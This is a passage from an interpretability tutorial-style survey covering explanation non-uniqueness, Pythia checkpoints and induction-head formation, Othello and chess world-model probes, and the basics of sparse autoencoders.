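All of this assumes that there is one right explanation to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested that assumption on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and has two hidden layers of three neurons. At least two recipes give the right answer:

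(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

They first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves. They then listed every consistent way to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 readings per circuit, or about 45,500 in total.

One neuron can have two readings. Suppose its activation is a + b, so it takes the values 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. The neuron computes OR if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and AND if it is between 1 and 2.

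Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and searching the network for places where interchange interventions would confirm them. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to match them to neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates.

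These counts make the problem look worse than it is for a careful student. Two circuits count separately even if they differ by one idle connection, and a task with four possible inputs has few cases that could expose a wrong explanation. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers are about as small as the XOR network. Still, an explanation that passes the standard tests may not be the only one that does, and Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the candidates to one.

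One response is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique as long as it predicts and controls the model's behaviour. Another is to set a stricter requirement, such as that an explanation also justify everything it leaves out, which is close to what Gupta and colleagues enforce in training. Students can use compiled models to check whether a test is strict enough. For example, two possible explanations of the fraction program are that the attention head averages `is_x` and that it reads the tokens directly. Both predict every output correctly, and only patching the separate coordinates shows which is true.

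### Reverse-engineering puzzles

In ARENA's monthly puzzles, entrants know the model's task but not its mechanism. McDougall created the puzzles in the spirit of Casper's challenges (*Monthly Algorithmic Problems in Mech Interp*, 2023). Depending on the puzzle, the model found the first unrepeated character in a string, added numbers or sorted a list.

Knowing a good program for a task may not help much with understanding a model trained on it. Tracr's sorting program uses two attention layers, one to count how many numbers are smaller than each number and one to move each number into place. The model in the October *Mech Interp Challenge* has only one attention layer. It writes out the sorted list one number at a time, so it could find the next number up at each step.

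Enouen found that the model in the counting puzzle from Bau Lab's *Mech Interp Puzzles* divides the ten symbols into four groups and counts each group with a different head in the second layer, rather than using the obvious solution of marking each symbol's first appearance and adding up the marks. One head detects only "b" and another only "f". A third counts "a", "d", "g" and "h" from traces that the first layer leaves on later tokens. The last counts "c", "e", "i" and "j", which weaken its attention to the start token and so remove a push towards low counts.

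When the output of one of these heads was replaced with its average, accuracy fell to 0% on lists containing that head's symbols and stayed at 100% on other lists. This is strong evidence for the division into groups, though not for every detail of how each head counts. All ten symbols play the same role in the task, so the grouping is probably an accident of training.

For its puzzle *Can you reverse engineer our neural network?*, the trading firm Jane Street designed a network and published all the weights. The network outputs 0 for almost every input, so solvers learn very little from trying examples and have to examine the weights. Because Jane Street designed the network, it can check their answers.

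### Compiled models in courses

Compiled models are also rare in teaching outside the courses described earlier. lacoco-lab's *Interpreting and Analyzing Neural Language Models* (2026), a seminar at Saarland University, assigns the first three sections of the RASP paper, but its schedule lists no work with a compiled network.

Part of the reason may be that Tracr produces models for Haiku, while students normally use PyTorch tools. Nanda offered a rough conversion to TransformerLens in a comment on the forum post announcing *Tracr*, but a course would have to maintain something like it. Compiled models are also less exciting to investigate because their mechanism is already known.

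Compiled transformers would fit easily beside ARENA's existing exercise on a trained bracket classifier. Weiss and colleagues check brackets by running the fraction program once for opening brackets and once for closing brackets, then subtracting the results to get a running tally. Lindner and colleagues compiled a bracket checker, so students could test their methods on it before turning to the trained classifier, whose first-layer head computes a similar tally.

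## Pythia checkpoints and how mechanisms form during training

Transformers acquire their mechanisms over thousands of training steps, unless a compiler writes them directly into the weights. To watch mechanisms form, students need *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at different points in training. They usually get these from Pythia, a family of language models from the research group EleutherAI.

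Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe eight model sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights. They trained each size twice, once on a public collection of English text called the Pile and once on a copy without near-duplicates. Within each set, all eight models saw the same data in the same order. One training step covers 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, and training lasts 143,000 steps. Each model has 154 checkpoints:

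| Steps | Checkpoints | Tokens between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (untrained) | 1 | |
| 1, 2, 4, … 512 | 10 | 2 million, rising to 0.5 billion |
| 1,000, 2,000, … 143,000 | 143 | 2.1 billion |

Pythia's checkpoints and public data order let researchers study when a model learned something and what data it had been trained on by then, which they can't tell from the finished model alone. Biderman and colleagues found that a model is no more likely to memorize a passage that comes late in training than one that comes early. They also found that accuracy on some questions depends on how often the relevant terms occur in the training data, but only after about 65,000 steps and mainly in models with at least 2.8 billion weights. Knowing the data order also let them rerun the last part of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced gender bias on a targeted test.

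### A checkpoint exercise

No set in ARENA's interpretability chapter is devoted to the checkpoints of a language model. Northeastern's Neural Mechanics course has a week on training dynamics, in which Bau Lab explains checkpoint analysis with induction heads as the example. A teacher can build an exercise from the same material:

1. Choose Pythia-160M and 17 checkpoints: every one from step 128 to step 10,000, then steps 20,000, 40,000, 80,000 and 143,000.
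2. Generate repeated blocks of random tokens, as in ARENA's exercise on induction heads, and use the same ones for every checkpoint.
3. At each checkpoint, compute the induction score of all 144 heads and the average loss on each copy.
4. Plot the results against training steps and find the interval in which they change.

TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module* documents how to choose a checkpoint by its index in the list or by its training step. Choosing by step is safer. For example, the *Model Selection Guide*, an online tutorial, loads `checkpoint_index=100` with the comment "Step 100,000", but index 100 is step 90,000 because the list begins with 11 checkpoints from steps 0 to 512.

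```python
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained(
    "pythia-160m", checkpoint_value=1000)
```

The untrained model's loss is about 10.8 on both copies, the same as for a uniform guess. The loss on the first copy then rises because the model learns to expect real text. Students should therefore plot the first copy's loss minus the second's to isolate the benefit of repetition.

They can also predict the result beforehand. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models with different batch sizes and text lengths and noted when the best head's induction score began to rise. With B texts per batch and C tokens per text, this happened after roughly

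steps = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Model size made no significant difference to when induction heads formed. For Pythia, the formula gives about 390 steps, or 0.8 billion tokens. For batches of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each, it gives 2,800 steps but only 46 million tokens. With larger batches, induction heads therefore form after fewer steps but more tokens, which helps explain why published estimates of when they form range from 64 million to 3 billion tokens.

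*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) provides figures for Pythia-1B that fit the prediction. Xu divides a head's attention to the right token by its typical attention elsewhere. For head 4.4, this ratio was 0.2 at step 256, 3.9 at step 512 and 172 at step 3,000. In a separate test at step 1,000, the strongest head had already reached 125. Most of the rise therefore occurred between steps 512 and 1,000, where Pythia has no checkpoints.

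### How spacing changes the picture

According to Bau Lab, the induction score rises sharply over about 50 million tokens, which is about 24 steps in Pythia. Suppose one model's score climbs steadily from step 512 to step 1,000, while another's jumps within 24 steps around step 800. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so students would get the same two points for both models. If they joined the points with a line, both rises would look gradual on a plot of just those steps and sudden on a plot of all 143,000.

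The only real remedy for checkpoints that are too far apart is to retrain the model and save more of them. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) retrained Pythia-14M and saved it every 100 steps for the first 20,000 steps. The data order and hardware differed from the original run, so the new checkpoints can't show exactly what happened between the original ones. teys7007 published a similar run, *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, because the original spacing is too coarse to resolve an early period when the model does worse than chance on the indirect object task.

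How sudden a change looks also depends on the axis. Many heads learn to attend mainly to the first token regardless of the text, a pattern called an *attention sink*. Xu describes a "sharp phase transition" in OLMo 1B, a newer model, where the share of such heads rose from 7.4% to 70.3% between two sampled checkpoints. Xu calls the rise in Pythia-1B, from 10.9% to 46.1% between steps 3,000 and 38,000, gradual. But the two OLMo checkpoints are 147 billion tokens apart, about half of Pythia's training. Per billion tokens, the share rose by 0.43 percentage points in OLMo and 0.48 in Pythia. OLMo's rise looks much steeper on a logarithmic axis because it happened later in training.

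Some measures also show a change late. Aoyama and colleagues point out that accuracy doesn't change when the right token climbs from last place in the model's ranking to second. In their example, accuracy on repeated tokens improved slightly later than the right token's average rank.

### Pythia and OLMo

OLMo and its relative OLMoE have public checkpoints as well, and their training was much longer. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses one billion of its seven billion weights for each token. Xu sampled about ten checkpoints of each model:

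| | Pythia-1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 3.0 trillion | 5.1 trillion |
| Earliest trained checkpoint | 2 million tokens | 2 billion | 20 billion |
| First sampled checkpoint with three strong induction heads | 6 billion | 23 billion | 20 billion |

OLMoE already has induction heads at its first checkpoint, so students cannot watch them form. Aoyama and colleagues left out OLMo for the same reason, since the first checkpoint of the version they considered was at 4 billion tokens. The OLMo models are better for studying what happens to a mechanism long after it forms. Comparisons with Pythia need care because the training data and architecture also differ.

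### The same algorithm in different heads

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, 2024) tracked how Pythia models performed four tasks over the course of training. One was indirect object identification. In the others, the model had to choose a pronoun that matches a name, choose a verb that agrees with its subject, and complete "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. They tested behaviour in models with up to 12 billion weights. In models with up to 2.8 billion, they also used an automatic method to search each checkpoint for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

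Models of very different sizes learned each task after similar numbers of tokens. Induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion, during or just before the models improved on the indirect object task.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at 30 billion. Head 5.9 was the main *successor head*, which makes the model more likely to predict the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". Late in training, head 11.0 took over this role. The model's performance stayed steady throughout these changes.

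To find out whether the algorithm changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching on the indirect object task to measure how much of the total effect passed through each of three steps: induction and duplicate-token heads inform the S-inhibition heads, the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers, and the name movers and copy-suppression heads determine the answer. The shares were mostly above 50%, and above 70% for the last step, and they did not shift dramatically during training. The pattern also held in larger models, with small differences. For example, Pythia-160M was the only model that did not use duplicate-token heads.

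The results from Tigges and colleagues are good evidence that the algorithm is stable when described coarsely. At each checkpoint, they picked out heads that fitted the expected roles, so their measure can show that these roles still matter but not that the heads fill them in the same way. They tested the algorithm's stability on one of the four tasks, with 70 sentences and one model family, and they expect that results might differ on harder tasks.

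Xu found similar turnover among induction heads. In all three models, the first and final sets of strong induction heads shared only about a third of their combined members. OLMoE's two strongest early heads had ratios that fell from 165 and 156 to 3 and 1 by the end. A student who picks the best heads in the finished model and traces them backwards would miss those two, so the exercise needs scores for every head at every checkpoint. Some heads that lost the induction pattern became duplicate-token heads, and removing those still damaged the model's copying.

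### Ten runs instead of one

A single training run cannot show which of these details are accidental. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, making ten per size with the originals. Each run had different random starting weights and a different data order.

Training was mostly consistent across runs. Performance began to improve around step 1,000 at every model size. Only two of the 50 runs, both with 410 million weights, had clearly abnormal accuracy, and their loss also spiked during training. Runs with similar accuracy could still answer individual multiple-choice questions differently. Agreement between runs on these questions settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

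Van der Wal and colleagues did not trace circuits in each run, so their results don't show whether the same heads or algorithms form every time. Checking this would make a good class project, with one run per group. The *lm-checkpoints* library can loop over both steps and runs. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of their training set-ups with three random seeds each, and the time at which induction heads appeared varied little between seeds.

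### Following features over time

Students can recognize an induction head at any checkpoint by its attention pattern. Features are harder to follow because a sparse autoencoder numbers its learned directions, or latents, arbitrarily. Latent 12 at one checkpoint has no connection with latent 12 at another.

One way to track features across checkpoints is to train a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint and then match similar latents. The small project *sparse features through time* did this for Pythia-70M and found that simpler features came first. Another way is to train a single *crosscoder*, which shares one set of latents across several checkpoints but gives each latent a separate vector at each checkpoint. If a latent's vector is close to zero at early checkpoints and grows later, the feature probably formed in between. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses the relative lengths of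 these vectors and also estimates how removing a latent would affect the model's performance.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* and found that most features start to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones appear later. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares ways of fitting autoencoders to the unembedding of Pythia-160M across checkpoints. An autoencoder fitted to the final checkpoint failed on early ones, and separate autoencoders did not number features consistently. One autoencoder shared across checkpoints solved both problems but needed many more weights.

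### Appearing together and causing

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists timing and ablation among the evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. Timing alone cannot establish a cause. Ablating heads in the finished model shows that the model uses them now, but not that they were necessary for the ability to develop. Researchers have to intervene during training to test that.

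In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) studied why induction heads form suddenly. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers on sequences of two labeled images followed by a repeat of one of them. The model had to output the repeated image's label. The labels were random in every sequence, so the model could not memorize them. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a long time, while the model guessed between the two labels in the sequence, then rose quickly to 99.99%.

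Singh and colleagues suspected that several parts of the circuit were slowing each other's development. For example, suppose a model must learn three numbers whose product is 1, and its loss is (1 − abc)²/2. Gradient descent changes a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc)bc. If all three numbers start at 0.1, this is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, or 90 times as large. Each number therefore grows slowly until the others have grown, and then all three improve together.

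To test this, they used *clamping*, which holds chosen activations at ideal values throughout training while the rest of the model learns:

| Clamped from the start | How the loss falls |
|---|---|
| Nothing | plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | much the same |
| All of the previous-token head's work | plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
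| Everything needed to find the matching image | smoothly, with no plateau |
| The previous-token head's work and the copying of the label | close to smoothly |

They concluded that three parts have to develop together: passing information forward from the previous token, matching the current image with the earlier one, and copying the label. Using more kinds of image delayed the matching, and using more labels delayed the copying. This is causal evidence about how the circuit forms, which ordinary checkpoints could not provide. However, the task is artificial, and a language model's circuit may have other bottlenecks.

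Other interventions change what the model learns from. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) varied the weight of certain tokens while training a very small language model. Increasing the weight made induction heads form earlier, and suppressing the tokens almost prevented the heads from forming. This shows what causes induction heads to form, but not how they affect the model afterward.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, addressed that second question with models built like Pythia-1B. They excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted by copying, which was 31.7% of the data. They then tested few-shot tasks such as naming a country's capital, where the model has to produce an answer instead of copying one:

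| | Ordinary training | Copyable tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that ever exceed an induction score of 0.8 (of 128) | 12 | 1 |
| Accuracy on repeated random tokens at step 5,000 | 93.7% | 13.3% |
| Average accuracy on 34 few-shot tasks | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| The same, when no example has the right answer | 15.1% | 22.1% |

Excluding the same number of random tokens left copying almost intact, at 93.5%, so the loss of copying came from which tokens were excluded. The second model never went through the sudden change, but it still formed function vector heads, which represent the task, and learned the few-shot tasks at about the same time as the first.

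The main comparison uses one run of each kind, but two further pairs of runs and a pair of 2.8-billion-weight models showed similar trends. The altered model could still copy to some extent, and by the end of training its accuracy on repeated random tokens was about a third of the ordinary model's. The experiment therefore shows that these few-shot abilities don't require many strong induction heads to form suddenly, but the weaker heads that remained may have contributed.

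## Othello and chess models and the idea of a world model

Researchers train small transformers on records of Othello or chess games and look inside them for a *world model*, a representation of the situation that produces the data. The alternative is that the model relies only on surface statistics, such as which moves tend to follow which. Board games suit this test because the list of moves determines the position exactly, so researchers know what the model should represent. That is harder to specify for ordinary text, because nobody can write down everything a paragraph describes.

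People use the term for claims of very different strength:

- **Decoding.** Someone with access to the model's activations can work out the position from them.
- **Use.** The model's own predictions depend on the part of the activations that carries the position.
- **Coherence.** The model's predictions follow the rules of the game throughout. Games that reach the same position get the same continuations, and games that reach different positions don't.

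*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a thought experiment in which a creature calls out legal Othello moves. You discover a grid of two kinds of seeds that matches your game, and infer that the creature bases its calls on the grid. Finding the seeds shows only that the state of the game can be decoded from them. To show that the creature uses the grid, you would have to move a seed and check whether the calls change.

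### Training a probe and checking it

A linear probe for one square of the board multiplies the residual stream x by a matrix and turns the result into probabilities:

p = softmax(Wx)

With a 512-dimensional stream and three possible states (black, white or empty), W has 512 × 3 = 1,536 weights. The student collects activations from many games, computes the true state of the square with a short program, and adjusts W until the probabilities fit the true states. The game model's weights stay fixed. The student then scores the probe on games not used in the fitting.

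A high score is ambiguous, because the probe itself may have learned the task. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to check. They trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an older language model. For the *control task*, they gave every word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by memorizing words. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

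| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes look equally good on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe can also learn a meaningless labelling almost as well, so its 97.3% is weaker evidence about ELMo.

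*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that such control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's tag. It may be better to design the control around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses controls of this kind for probes whose labels depend partly on how early a state occurs in a model's reasoning. One control gives all states at the same position the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by reading the position.

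### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so you can't work out its current colour just from who placed it.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares such as "C4", without the board or the rules. The trained model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To rule out memorization, they trained another copy without any games that open with C5, which removes a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was 0.02%.

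Linear probes did badly. Even at the best layer of the trained network, they misclassified 20.4% of squares, only a little better than the 26.7% they misclassified in a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified just 1.7% of squares in the trained network and 25.4% in the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board nonlinearly.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that the nonlinear probe, rather than the model, computed the board. The same kind of probe could not compute the board from the random network's activations, which partly answers this worry. But the model might still have done only part of the calculation, and the probe the rest.

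To test whether the model uses the board state that the probe reads, Li and colleagues edited the model's activations until the probe's output changed for one square. They then compared the model's N highest-ranked moves with the N legal moves on the edited board, counting both wrong moves and missing ones as errors. The average number of errors was 2.68 without the edit and 0.12 with it. Each wrong move also displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means the edited model made about one wrong move per 17 boards. The edits worked just as well on boards that legal play can never produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the model uses the board state, because it cannot have memorized moves for boards that never occur.

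### "Mine" and "yours"

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed only the labels. They asked the probe whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), instead of whether it is black or white. At the best layer for each, the probes scored:

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
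| Linear, black/white/empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 98.7% |
| Linear, mine/yours/empty | 99.6% |

The coding suits a model that has to predict both players' moves, because the rules are the same for both. Some attention heads also alternate between players, attending to only one player's moves at each turn.

A little algebra explains why the old labels defeated a linear probe. Let m be +1 for my disc and −1 for yours, and let t be +1 if it is black's turn and −1 if it is white's. The disc's colour, +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

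colour = m × t

A linear probe that reads m and t can only compute am + bt + d. It would have to give a positive result for (1, 1) and (−1, −1), whose sum is 2d, and a negative one for (1, −1) and (−1, 1), whose sum is also 2d. No value of d can do both. A nonlinear probe needs just two hidden units, because

m × t = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

So the nonlinear probe may well have done the last step itself, as the sceptics suspected. But that step is trivial, and the model was already doing the difficult part, keeping track of the flips. Nanda and colleagues conclude that researchers can project their own preconceptions onto a model by probing for the variable that seems natural to a person.

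Their comparison with a random network is less helpful, because the random network scored about 35%, while always answering "empty" would score about 46%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, provides a better baseline by training classifiers on move summaries that ignore flips. The fullest summary records whether anyone has played on a square, which player did, and how long ago. A classifier given only this summary predicts 80% of squares correctly, so a linear black/white probe's 74% accuracy is no evidence that the model tracks flips.

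For the mine/yours labels, the baseline is 81%. Garg measures how much of the remaining gap a probe closes:

(probe accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The linear mine/yours probe closes 92% of it.

Knowing the right variable also made editing simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream at each layer. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors on average, about as few as the older method, and erasing one left 0.02. They also found a direction for discs flipped by the latest move. Subtracting it reduced errors from 1.69 to 0.49, so the model uses this information too, though the edit was less reliable.

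### Repeating the experiment

For a class working on ARENA's Othello-GPT set, the published results contain enough detail to repeat the main experiment in six steps:

1. Load the model in TransformerLens, generate random legal games, and write a program that computes the true board after every move.
2. Train a linear black/white/empty probe on the stream after the sixth layer. Expect about 75%.
3. Compare it with a board on which nobody ever flips a disc.
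4. Retrain the probe using only positions where it is black's turn, then test it on white's turns. According to the algebra, it should work on the first set and swap the colours on the second.
5. Relabel the discs as "mine" and "yours" and train one probe on all positions. Expect about 99%.
6. Choose a disc, add the direction for the other player at several layers, and check the model's top moves against the rules on the edited board.

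The fourth step is the most instructive, because it lets students discover the right variable from a systematic error. They should treat passes separately, because when a player has no legal move, the turn order changes but the input doesn't show it. Garg found that the model's legal-move rate is 99.94% overall but 98.67% after a pass.

The choice of layer matters little near the top of the model. In *From States to Dynamics* (2026), probe accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points over the last three layers. The study used TransformerLens's old defaults, which centre the residual stream, so a probe trained on those activations may not work on activations from the original weights.

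A student whose probe reaches 99% and clearly beats the no-flip baseline can conclude that a single matrix is enough to recover the position from this layer, at least for games like those in the test. The score doesn't show that later layers use that information, as the pyvene experiment on pronouns illustrated. The same caution applies to probes for truth or deception in larger models. A low score supports even weaker conclusions, since the student may have chosen the wrong labels.

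### Chess and the skill of the players

Chess is harder to represent than Othello because each square has 13 possible states instead of three. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained two models on 16 million games between people, written as plain text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and read one character at a time. Unlike random Othello games, these games reflect the players' skill, so Karvonen also tested whether the models represent it, using a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050.

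| | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Legal moves | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Board probe | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Board probe, random weights | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| Skill probe | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Skill probe, random weights | 70.2% | 69.3% |
| Legal on the edited board, without the edit | 41.0% | 40.5% |
| Legal on the edited board, with the edit | 90.4% | 92.0% |

Karvonen also used the "mine" and "yours" labels, training separate probes for white's and black's moves. A chess probe can take a shortcut by guessing that pieces are on their starting squares, since many stay there for much of a game. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) excluded starting positions and empty squares from the score. The probe's F1 score, which penalizes both misses and false alarms, fell only from 0.99 to 0.98.

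Karvonen found a piece that the model was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the residual stream, leaving the game text unchanged. Without the edit, many of the model's moves used the deleted piece, which explains the low baseline. The edit also had side effects, in one example making other pawns less distinct in the probe's readout. Trying several edit strengths for each move and keeping one that worked raised the success rate to about 98%, so that figure is an upper limit.

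To edit skill, Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones and took the difference. Adding this vector to the 16-layer model barely changed its win rate against the weakest level of the Stockfish chess engine, from 69.6% to 72.3%. When games began with 20 random moves, it raised the win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The skill probe classified 99.4% of these games as low-skill, so it is likely that the model was imitating weak players and the vector partly reversed this. The vector affects how well the model plays, but it may contain anything that differs between strong and weak players' games, not necessarily an estimate of their rating.

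### A patchwork of local rules

Probes and edits don't show how Othello-GPT works out the board from the moves. The interim report *othellogpt learned a bag of heuristics*, from a 2024 research programme, found evidence that the model uses many independent rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule, roughly, shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" if someone plays A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule is sometimes wrong, and the model then doesn't settle on the right answer until later layers.

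Rules of this kind also appear in the step from board to moves. For about three quarters of the 1,036 disc patterns that make a move legal, the report found a neuron in layers 4 to 6 that detects the pattern almost perfectly, either alone or along with other patterns that allow the same move. Removing pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the associated move by 1.5% on average and hardly affected other moves. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which is useful because corner moves are impossible in the first few turns.

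The report does not rule out that the model also contains a single compact algorithm, but it presents a "bag of heuristics" as more likely. It also suggests that the model may be much too large for its task, which would leave room to memorize many rules, so a smaller one might learn something more systematic. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu found that even a model with one layer and one attention head plays fairly well and encodes information about the board linearly. The larger models they tested used this information only in certain layers and at certain stages of the game.

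Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs that Othello-GPT uses more than one method. From about move 30, it often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. It may be using a shortcut, since most empty squares are legal moves late in the game. Yet editing the board representation late in the game worked, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99, so the model still uses that representation even if it also has a shortcut.

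Readers of the 2024 report replied that a patchwork may be close to the best possible algorithm for this architecture. Updating the board one move at a time takes up to 60 steps, but the model has only eight layers. It also can't reuse the board it computed for the previous move, because that board is complete only in a late layer, and the earlier layers computing the new board can't read it. The model therefore has to combine partial information in parallel. An ordinary program that checks for legal moves would also look like many local tests to someone who saw only the processor's operations.

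A large set of rules can also have a short description. *exploring how othellogpt computes its world model*, a write-up of a bachelor's thesis, describes flips with a single template in which a certain number of "mine" discs lie in a given direction before the next "yours" disc. Filling in every square, direction and number turns this template into a great many rules. If the model's rules cover the cases this evenly, its predictions could be coherent even though no neuron contains the whole algorithm, but only its behaviour can show whether they are.

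### Tests of coherence

Even a nearly perfect rate of legal moves is weak evidence that a model has learned the rules of a game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a version of Connect Four in which players keep dropping discs into seven columns until all are full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Perfect prediction of the legal moves in every position, however, would prove that a model has learned the rules.

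They propose two tests that look further ahead:

- **Compression.** Take two games that reach the same position. The model should accept exactly the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction.** Take two games that reach different positions. Some continuation must be legal after one and illegal after the other, and the model should tell them apart.

A model that picks Connect Four columns at random passes the compression test and fails the distinction test completely. Vafa and colleagues report that models trained on Othello do well on the usual measures but, on these tests, fall far short of a coherent model of the game. Their standard is strict, since a pair of games fails the compression test if the model treats even one continuation differently. The results also depend on how much probability the model must assign to a move for it to count as accepted.

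An incoherent world model can still cause practical problems. In the same paper, transformers trained on taxi routes in Manhattan chose a valid turn almost every time and usually found the shortest route. But their implied street map contained impossible streets, and their route planning broke down when the researchers added detours.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025) argue for world models by comparing seven language models that they trained on Othello, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar board features, so the original finding is unlikely to be peculiar to one network. However, similar features are evidence about how models represent the board, and two models can share them while making the same mistakes about which positions are equivalent.

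Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model does with its representation when it has to learn something new. For their *inductive bias probe*, they assign each position a label of 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune the model on a few labelled examples, and record its predictions for other games. They repeat this with many random labellings and calculate two scores:

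R = probability of the same prediction, given the same position

D = probability of different predictions, given different positions

A model that gives every game the same label gets a perfect R but a D of zero, so a model has to do well on both. The test depends only on whether two positions are identical, so unlike an ordinary probe, it gives the same result whether one describes the board as black and white or as mine and yours.

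The Othello models tended to group positions by their legal next moves instead of by the whole board, which makes sense because they were trained only to predict legal moves. This is consistent with the earlier probes, which could read the full board even near the end of the network. The information was there, but a few new examples were not enough to make the models use it when generalizing.

A patchwork can therefore be a usable model for the task that produced it. Othello-GPT responds correctly to edited boards, including impossible ones, which a list of memorized sequences could not do. A patchwork is less reliable for other tasks. Vafa and colleagues found that models with a stronger bias towards the true state performed better when fine-tuned on new tasks that depend on that state.

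## Sparse autoencoders and feature browsers

A probe can only find a property that someone has thought to look for. Researchers who probed Othello-GPT for black and white discs, for example, missed that it represents discs as "mine" and "yours". A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns a large set of directions from a model's activations, without labels, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. Each unit of an SAE is called a *latent*, and researchers have to work out afterwards what it represents, if anything.

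### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be the residual stream at one token. The encoder computes an activation fᵢ for each latent, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions dᵢ in proportion:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here eᵢ contains latent i's encoder weights, and bᵢ and c are biases. An SAE usually has many more latents than x has dimensions. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a *sparsity penalty*, which makes it expensive to use many latents at once. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, use this loss:

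L = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise halve every activation and double the length of every direction, which would halve the penalty without making the SAE any sparser.

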